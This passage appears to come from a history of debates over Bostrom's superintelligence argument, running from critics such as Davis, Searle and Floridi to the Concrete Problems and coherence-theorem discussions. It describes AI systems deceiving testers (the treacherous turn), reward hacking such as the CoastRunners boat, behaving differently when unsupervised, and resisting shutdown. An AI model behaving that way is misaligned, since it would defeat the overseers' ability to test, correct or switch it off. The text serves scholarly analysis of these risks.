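Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the most detailed critical reviews, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in March 2015. He called the book's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but objected to what came after them.

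Bostrom writes equations for the growth of intelligence as if it were a single number. Davis expected him to call this a simplification, but argued that the predicted leap from human to superhuman intelligence depends on it. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that works across species. Extra speed only saves time, because a machine a tenth as fast can do the same work in ten times as long. More intelligence also does not always bring more power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison was the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

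MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had offered his equations only as illustrations, and that Davis had underrated the importance of speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a scientist does about 115 years of work in an hour. MIRI admitted that this advantage shrinks when a discovery depends on something slow, such as building a particle accelerator. This is a large concession, because most experiments and nearly all manufacturing depend on physical processes that take time. Speed alone would make a machine formidable at programming and design, but we cannot infer from it how quickly the machine could take control of land, energy and matter.

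Davis also thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine ethics. Bostrom had compared the task to computer vision, which is hard to reduce to operations on memory registers, yet he assumed that researchers would solve vision. Davis argued that a machine that can manipulate people must already know what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. MIRI replied, as it had to Loosemore, that a machine can understand a motive without acquiring it. It also distinguished ethics from vision. Anyone can see whether a program is improving at visual puzzles, but people disagree about ethics, and a machine with bad ethics may be just as powerful as one with good ethics.

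Davis proposed a concrete rule under which programmers would choose a group of admirable people who are now dead and tell the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They must be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds. MIRI found the idea interesting and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something fixed at a particular time. However, someone would still have to express "seriously disapproved of" in code.

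Suppose the programmers train a model to predict the disapproval, and it wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. If the machine considers a million bad plans, about 100 will get through. A machine that only needed a decent plan might never pick one of these, but a machine that always takes the highest-scoring plan will pick one whenever it scores higher than all the good plans. The argument's premise about extreme means implies that this will happen. Davis's rule would therefore need a predictor that is accurate on the strange plans that no biography describes.

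Davis's other safeguard was an off switch inside the robot, out of its reach, which would cut the power or set off a small grenade. This would work on a robot with one body, but it would not stop a program that had copied itself to other computers or talked its owner out of using the switch. Davis accepted that something could always go wrong. He had no objection in principle to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, but he thought nobody would need them in the foreseeable future.

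### Too early to worry

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about people developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot, perhaps had more intention than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and circles a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system dies down. But it cannot distinguish a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

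Much of this criticism is about malevolence, which the utility-maximiser argument does not assume. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) illustrated this with invasive species, which can wipe out their competitors without hating them. Brooks's remark that deep learning gives a machine no overarching goals is more relevant. Like Karnofsky's point about Google Maps, it challenges the assumption that the AI people were building would have an objective to pursue in the world. MIRI expected programmers to build machines that plan because planning is useful. That is a reasonable forecast of what people will want, but it does not follow from anything deep learning could do in 2014.

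Brooks's argument about dates was weaker. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, and concluded that nobody knows when it will come. Yet earlier in the same essay he had written that a machine with a will of its own would most likely take centuries. Sotala pointed out in a comment that the study gives reason to doubt both that human-level AI is near and that it is far off. MIRI also noted that Bostrom had not claimed it was close. In a 2013 survey, experts' median estimates were a 50 per cent chance of it by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070, and Bostrom thought they should have given more weight to later dates.

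Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a widely remembered comparison between evil AI and overpopulation on Mars. In an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

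The Martian overpopulation to which Ng compared AI risk would develop slowly, and colonists could respond when it became a nuisance. In Bostrom's scenario, the first machine powerful enough to be a serious danger may also be powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, so there might be no later opportunity. MIRI also worried that safe general AI could take longer to develop than general AI. If general AI were 200 years away and safe general AI 250, the long wait would be little comfort. Neither reply deals with Ng's complaint that he could not see any useful work to do, since a problem can be urgent even when researchers don't know how to work on it.

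In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander collected statements of concern by senior AI researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He doubted that there was much of a controversy, because he thought sceptics and believers agreed that nobody should panic and that a few bright people should look into the problem, and differed mainly in which point they stressed. This fits some critics better than others. Ng did not want to spend his own time on the problem, and Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time.

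### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are elected for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

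Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 per cent. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

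The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked experts only about the timing of superintelligence and had inferred their views on the threat from their answers. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about the danger as evidence that there was none. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same figures would support a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

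They also said that Bostrom had asked the question Etzioni left out. In his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so this sample was also small. According to FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, a fuller comparison by Dafoe and Russell found that the two surveys had similar results.

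Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of his data and said differences of detail remained. The rebuttal refutes the headline, but the poll is still informative about urgency, since a quarter of respondents thought superintelligence would never come and none expected it within ten years. Larger surveys, starting in 2016, asked researchers about both dates and outcomes.

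### Chalmers and the road to superintelligence

Philosophers had begun to discuss these questions before Bostrom's book appeared. In 2010, David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He argued that people would build human-level AI, and that this would lead to AI above human level because whatever method produced the first could be improved. Those machines would then design better ones, until one was as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument assumed that nothing would intervene, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

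He identified the third step as a good one to challenge. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the twentieth is almost seven times as capable as the starting point. But if a gain of 10 per cent yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the improvements never stop but add up to only about 21 per cent. In both cases each machine can build a better one, so that ability alone does not guarantee superintelligence.

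MIRI replied to Davis by citing Chalmers, whose version of the argument refers to programming ability and various reasoning abilities instead of one quantity called intelligence. This answers Davis's objection to treating intelligence as a single number. But the doubt about diminishing returns applies equally to programming ability, and only evidence about how such improvements go in practice could resolve it.

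Chalmers contrasted two views of how intelligence relates to values. The first, which he associated with Hume, is that they are independent, so a superintelligence could value anything. The second, which he associated with Kant, is that a fully rational system would also be moral, so greater intelligence might bring better values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis agrees with the Humean view, at least when intelligence means planning and prediction. Chalmers could not rule out the Humean view, so he discussed ways to control a machine's values and to confine it to a simulated world while people studied it.

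The journal published a symposium on Chalmers's paper in 2012, with 26 contributions. The contributors included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. Although Goertzel had found the Institute's fears badly supported, he asked whether humanity should build a moderately superhuman "AI nanny" to hold back anything more powerful until people understood it better. Chalmers had spent much of his paper on whether a person could survive as a computer program, and the symposium discussed that question more than the utility function.

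### Searle and the missing desires

John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014. His best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, describes a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding his answers. Searle concluded from it that running a program is never enough for understanding. In the review, he argued against Bostrom on the same grounds, saying that a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives and so cannot set out to destroy us. He said that the malice we fear in a superintelligence would have to be real, which would require the machine to be conscious.

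The review is a useful test case because the utility-maximiser argument can be restated without mental words, and doesn't require the program to want paperclips or fear being switched off. A program predicts what would follow from each available plan, computes a number for each prediction, and sends the plan with the highest number to its motors. If the number depends only on paperclips, and a garden stands on land that could hold a paperclip factory, the plan with the highest number removes the garden. Plans in which somebody switches the program off also receive low numbers, so the program will tend to output plans that prevent this.

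Searle's own Chinese room thought experiment makes it difficult for him to argue that a machine without understanding could never plan as well as a superintelligence, since the man in the room gives perfect answers. Searle also conceded in his review that if a computer can fly planes and win at chess, its lack of consciousness does not matter for most purposes. Chalmers had made the same point about superintelligence in 2010, observing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom, in a footnote, had called "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns.

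Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, argued against Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. He pointed out that Google was putting great effort into making its self-driving cars safe without first asking whether they were conscious. Hibbard was not simply siding with Yudkowsky, with whom he had argued about smiley faces in 2006. Levine's sympathetic summary of Searle's view, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares computers to fires and nuclear reactions, which it says are dangerous only insofar as people misuse them. The comparison unintentionally supports Hibbard's point, because a fire that starts by accident can burn down a house without anyone misusing it.

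MIRI gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes because of faulty software in 2012. The case shows that automated decisions can do great damage without malice, but it provides no evidence that software would gather resources or resist being switched off, which is the more controversial part of the argument.

Searle also held that symbols in a computer mean something only to the people who use them. This is relevant to the earlier question of whether a paperclip program would maximise paperclips or only the number on its counter. But the answer depends on how the program's sensors, memory and planning connect, which engineers can investigate without a theory of consciousness. Searle's objection therefore does not refute the argument about how such a machine would behave, though it is a good reason not to describe machines as scheming or resentful.

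### Danaher and the evidence problem

John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) raised a more awkward difficulty by comparing AI doomsayers to philosophers of religion who defend belief in God against the evidence of pointless suffering. Sceptical theists say that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so our failure to find a reason for some terrible event does not show that none exists. Their critics reply that if there may always be a hidden justification, it becomes hard to trust our moral judgement about anything.

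Danaher saw the same move in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where good behaviour in tests fails to show that a machine is safe. He argued that people may either reject the reasoning, because they find it absurd that no amount of good behaviour should reassure them, or accept it and so have another reason to stop such machines from being built. He wanted the participants to say more clearly what kind of possibility they meant, since a merely conceivable deception should count for less than a likely one.

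Tests are worthless only if a treacherous machine would pass every one. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and a safe machine always passes. If a treacherous machine also always passes, 30 clean results leave the odds unchanged. If it fails one test in ten on average, its chance of passing all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, and 30 clean results reduce the probability that the machine is treacherous from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

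Bostrom had reason to expect a superintelligence to be good at deceiving its testers, because it would know what they were looking for. He had less reason to expect this of the weaker machines that would presumably come first. Researchers might also examine a machine's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Danaher's comparison gives anyone who relies on the treacherous turn a reason to say what evidence would count against it, though it does not refute the idea.

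### Floridi's two churches

The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi was less patient with the whole debate. In his spring 2015 article *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he divided the participants into two churches. The Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future and may dominate humanity. The AItheists, with Searle as their leading example, insist that computers could never think. Floridi repeated the case for a wider audience in his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, where he called true AI "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it.

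In the 2015 article, Floridi conceded that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He thus accepted the argument's conclusion for any machine that satisfies its first premise, and disputed only whether such a machine will exist. He also mocked extrapolation from Moore's law by repeating a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, which have been growing steadily since 1929, will eventually be larger than the planet. His mockery was fair to some enthusiasts, but Bostrom did not base his case on Moore's law.

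Floridi's account of technology is hard to reconcile with his confidence. He argued that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were outperforming people at more and more tasks because they process large amounts of data in surroundings that people have adapted to them. On his account, a phone beats chess masters without thinking, much as a dishwasher cleans plates. But if machines can outperform us without understanding anything, a machine might not need true AI to plan dangerously well either. Floridi would have to explain why long-range planning is different from chess, and he does not do so in his articles.

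Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, before July 2018. None did. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, judges in five-minute text conversations picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Floridi would say, consistently with his position, that this shows skill at a task rather than thought.

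Floridi's complaint about priorities does not depend on these forecasts. He thought concern about superintelligence distracted people in rich countries from famine, poverty and environmental disaster, and from the harm they could do with existing technology. Floridi (2016) wanted people to use AI against those evils and share its benefits. Someone might agree with all of this and still think it worth paying a few dozen researchers to study how to control future machines.

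### From superintelligence to machine learning problems

Safety researchers meanwhile changed how they presented their subject. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group whose founders included Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter on research priorities. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with the aim that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed, including Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and was sceptical of stories of machines taking over. The letter did not mention superintelligence or paperclips, and signing it did not commit anyone to the utility-maximiser argument.

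The document accompanying the letter, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, was more specific. It divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was the right one. In the earlier example of ten units of land, a program that correctly devotes all ten to clips passes verification but fails validity, because its owner also wanted a garden. Control concerns what people can do after discovering such a mistake. The discussion of long-term control referred to Omohundro and Bostrom, so the document still included the older argument.

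*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of real AI systems. It said that such accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent agents, and warned that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Its main example was an imaginary cleaning robot. It described five problems, including safe exploration and how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. The experiments it suggested for each problem were a reply to Ng's complaint that there was nothing productive to do.

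#### Negative side effects

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. This example, which a student could program in an afternoon, illustrates Russell's point about variables that the objective leaves out.

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the robot for its impact on its surroundings. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. Walking through the vase takes two steps and walking around it takes four. The penalty subtracts a further λ points for each object whose state the robot changes, including the box.

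| Plan | No penalty | With penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 8 | 8 − 2λ |
| Around the vase | 6 | 6 − λ |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase. If λ is between 2 and 6, it walks around the vase, and if λ is above 6, it does not move. The method is attractive because the designers never had to mention vases, but they did have to choose λ and decide what counts as a change.

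The designers also have to decide what to compare the room with. If they compare it with how it was at the start, the robot is penalised when somebody else picks up a mug, and so has a reason to stop them. Amodei and colleagues saw this problem and proposed comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot then has to predict what would have happened without it, which is manageable in a small room but much harder in a city.

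They also considered penalising a robot's influence, which is closer to the original worry about power. Their measure of influence was empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's possible actions carry about the states that could follow. They explained that this measure would not work as it stood. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, since it can either press the button or not. Penalising empowerment might also lead a robot to break a vase now in order to lose the power to break it later.

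#### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues used the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can cover its camera instead of cleaning the room. They also described a robot whose designers measure its work by how much bleach it uses, a sensible measure that the robot can exploit by pouring bleach down the drain. Omohundro had given an earlier example, a chess robot that raises its register of wins instead of playing. His example required a machine that could inspect and alter itself, whereas the cleaning robot only needs a camera it can cover.

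In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei gave a real example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players. The score was clearly the wrong objective, even though the program was far from superintelligent.

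Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of these problems into small computer games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each game has a reward that the program receives and a performance score that is hidden from the program, so researchers can measure how far the reward departs from what the designers wanted. In one game, the program should water tomatoes, but it can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. In another, the program can take a shortcut, which loses it points only if a supervisor is present. They tested two standard learning programs, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

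These examples were much more precise than the genie stories. Researchers could now settle disagreements about a penalty or a training method by experiment. They could also accept all the examples and still reject Bostrom's conclusion. The boat races badly because of its reward, but it does not acquire more computers to raise its score, and it would not resist being unplugged. The cleaning robot breaks a vase because it is in the way, not because the robot could use the materials. Engineers could now demonstrate incomplete objectives, but the claim that a capable system would seize resources to serve them still rested on the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom.

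The supervisor game comes closest to the treacherous turn, since a program can learn to behave differently when nobody is watching. The program learns this by experiencing both situations many times and receiving different rewards in them, but Bostrom's machine has to work out, without having tried it, that behaving well now will give it a better chance later.

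## Whether coherent choice implies goal pursuit, 2017–2023

Omohundro had used a theorem from economics to argue that a sufficiently advanced machine would turn itself into a utility maximiser. If he was right, it makes little difference whether engineers set out to build one. Between 2017 and 2023, safety researchers argued about whether the mathematics supports his conclusion.

### The theorem and the money pump

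The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of ten boxes of clips and a 30 per cent chance of none. The theorem uses four axioms about an agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
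2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when that chance is low enough.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.

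Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are a compact way of writing down the preferences. If preferences over ten outcomes are complete and transitive, a ranked list of the ten can replace 45 pairwise comparisons. With all four axioms, ten utilities are enough to work out the agent's preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes have high utilities.

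The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a real agent will satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are meant to supply one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to exchange any item for one it prefers. It starts with A, pays 1 to swap it for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. The agent now has A again but is 3 poorer, and anyone who knows its preferences can repeat the trades. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

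### Yudkowsky's family of theorems

Yudkowsky generalised from examples like this one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that any agent whose choices do not fit expected utility is following a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy would have left it strictly better off by its own standards.

In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with. She is worse off however much she values oranges, provided that she likes apples at all. Her mistake was to trade at inconsistent rates, giving 4 apples for each orange she got but accepting only 2 or 3 for each orange she gave up.

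Another example concerns a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If no single price per life fits his spending decisions, he could move the same money around and save more people. If a price does fit, it describes his choices from the outside. Yudkowsky pointed out that the administrator need never think of a price, and may find the idea offensive.

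To show where probabilities come in, Yudkowsky adapted the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, but they also prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires u(1 million) > 0.9 × u(5 million). The second requires 0.5 × u(1 million) < 0.45 × u(5 million), which simplifies to u(1 million) < 0.9 × u(5 million) and contradicts the first.

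Yudkowsky used a switch to show how this inconsistency can lose a person money. The switch is initially set to the certain million, and a coin flip will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble on 5 million, because they prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. If they win the flip, the choice is between a 90 per cent chance of 5 million and a certain 1 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back.

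A commenter on the LessWrong post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objected that this trick works only if everyone agrees about the odds. Someone who believes that moving the switch changes the odds may be right to pay. The commenter compared the trick to the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed in the 1990s. Those trades were profitable only as long as the fund's probabilities were correct. Another commenter replied that the bets can use coins that everyone knows to be fair. This answers the objection to Yudkowsky's example, but a machine in the world will seldom have such reliable odds.

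Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI was more qualified than his title. He accepted that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argued that if people cannot catch a powerful machine wasting resources, they should expect it to look to them like an expected utility maximiser. He admitted in a footnote that his examples were not proofs, and called them "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

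### The twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then at Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley, argued that a machine can look like an expected utility maximiser without being dangerous or even having a goal. Karnofsky had remarked in 2012 that one could fit a utility function to anything Google Maps does. Shah showed how to do this for any system, by assigning utility 1 to every possible history of the world in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history.

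His best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it acts three times, and each time it can twitch, stay still or grab a nearby battery. There are 27 possible sequences. If twitching three times has utility 1 and the other 26 sequences have utility 0, the robot maximises its utility by twitching every time. The same method works for a chess program, a rock or a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about how a system behaves from being told that it maximises one.

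Money pumps also no longer show that an agent's choices are incoherent if its utility can depend on whole histories. The agent that paid 3 to get back to A may prefer histories in which it holds C, then B, then A, and may think that sequence was worth the money.

Shah's twitching robot resembles a random number generator connected to a motor. If it breaks down after an hour, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives a score of 1 to breaking down after exactly an hour. A robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible would instead have reason to protect its battery and to stop people from switching it off.

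Shah first wrote the utility function so that the robot earned one point for each step at which it did what it would in fact do. A researcher who had helped write an earlier paper with a similar construction noticed a problem. Suppose the robot always twitches, and people will switch it off after three twitches. It earns 3 points by twitching, but it would earn 9 if it used its first move to disable the switch and then twitched nine times. Twitching from the start is therefore not the best plan, and a robot maximising this function has a reason to resist being switched off. The problem disappears if the robot earns no more points once it departs from its actual behaviour, or if only complete histories receive a score.

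Shah added an argument for readers who thought his recipe was too clever. He considered a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. Such an AI would presumably be at least as dangerous as one in our world, but without probabilities, little is left of the theorem except transitivity. Shah argued that it would be very strange if we could deduce that a machine will take over the world from the fact that it chooses A over C whenever it chooses A over B and B over C.

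Shah also questioned the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. A function could score every history correctly except one, in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, and give that one a 1 instead of a 0. A machine that maximised this slightly wrong function would do hardly any harm. The familiar disasters come from functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people's experiences should be real. Those functions describe goals, and Shah thought the argument for AI risk should refer to goals directly.

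He did not claim that AI would be safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems because such systems would be useful, but that forecast needs evidence about what engineers will do.

### Attempts to rule out the trivial functions

Shah's recipe depends on utility functions that nobody would naturally call goals. His critics therefore looked for a principled way to exclude them.

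#### Outcomes in the world

Yudkowsky's examples concern apples, money and lives, and some readers thought he never meant to include utility functions that score an agent's movements. If utility depends only on what an agent has at the end, going from A back to A wastes 3. Shah agreed that the theorem implies more under this restriction, but objected that the restriction is itself an assumption about the AI, which the theorem does not support.

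He also doubted that it would be enough. A full description of the world at one moment includes worn motors, memories and the robot's own records, which reveal much of what the robot did earlier. To exclude the twitching function, we would have to describe the world coarsely, keeping only the kinds of features people care about. Even then, a robot that is indifferent between all outcomes maximises its utility by doing anything, including twitching. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* observed that human values don't fit the restriction, since people would prevent past suffering if they could.

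The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in February 2019. The theorem describes hypothetical choices at a single instant, while the argument about AI concerns actual choices over months or years. A rigorous version of the argument first needs a definition of coherence for choices made over time.

#### Complexity

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test. One program could predict its behaviour by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement whose consequences match what the robot actually brings about, but it would be far longer and predict no better.

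The same is true if the twitches are irregular. A list of 100 unpredictable moves, with three options for each, takes about 158 bits to write down. A utility function that singles out this list has to contain the same information, and the predictor also needs code for the maximising. By contrast, "It will play whatever is most likely to win" is a short description of a chess engine, and it helps predict moves in positions that nobody has listed.

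Shah replied that the test would count too many systems as goal-directed. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to a looser version of the test, which Fernandez also offered, where the best way to model a system depends on who is modelling it. It is weaker against the version about the shortest program, because what Shah's relatives know about computers doesn't affect the length of the shortest program.

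A mouse probably passes the test, so passing it cannot be enough to make something dangerous. One commenter suggested that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser that the best model has to include. This seems right, but it adds capability as a separate premise. Another commenter pointed out that the test is of little use for a machine that nobody has built. We would have to know how the machine behaves before we could find the shortest program that predicts its behaviour, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people.

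A simple limit on complexity would not work either, because human values are also complex. Shah was content with much of the proposal anyway, because it based the argument on goal-directedness, as he had asked.

#### Behaviour in other circumstances

Other critics wanted to consider what a system would do in situations that have not arisen. If a robot rolls across a room to its charger once, countless utility functions fit its behaviour. But if it reaches the charger every time we move the charger, block the path or start the robot in another corner, a single utility function that values being at the charger explains all the runs. The twitching robot, by contrast, would ignore a lever that prevents someone from cutting its power, which rules out the idea that it wants to twitch for as long as possible.

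Shah's recipe can still fit the new evidence by giving a score of 1 to ignoring the lever, but someone has to add a similar clause for every new situation. The test therefore works best with a limit on complexity. A LessWrong commenter argued that coherence theorems used this way could make real predictions even about a bacterium looking for food, because food and energy are limited and biologists know what wasting them would mean.

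Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation is no longer an empty description once we know how a system would behave in other circumstances. But he had been criticising an argument about any intelligent machine, and that argument starts with no such information. Researchers would have to study a particular system to get it.

### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepted in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that any behaviour could be coherent. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, for example, may have wanted a few days in Paris rather than fallen for a money pump. But Grace argued that Shah had shown only that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. It could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

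Grace also argued that we cannot tell whether an agent is coherent from its actions alone, because coherence depends on how those actions fit its preferences. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

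In her software example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week and cannot attend the morning classes, which is worse than the original deal. Someone could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant in fact wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep their money, it has a reason to change how it weighs one against the other.

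Grace guessed that such changes would usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve, and is much less likely to develop a preference for one exact sequence of trades. The change leaves the agent similar but less wasteful, much as a company achieves more when it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its policies. This process would rarely produce agents like the twitching robot.

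She offered these as plausible hypotheses, without experiments or proofs, and did not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais experiment, even though they have had hundreds of thousands of years to improve.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would make itself more coherent without outside help. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely losses have to be large enough to deserve its attention. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money must be good because it approved of each trade.

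The condition about likely losses may often not be met. Suppose an agent would lose 3 in a full circle of trades but has only a 1 per cent chance of ever meeting someone who offers them. Its expected loss is 0.03, so if examining and repairing its preferences costs 1, it does better to leave them alone. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2012 about agents that never meet a clever bookmaker. An agent may also find a cheaper solution. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that it could learn to refuse one particular series of trades and keep the preferences that made it vulnerable.

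### Ngo's request for a definition, and what Shah conceded

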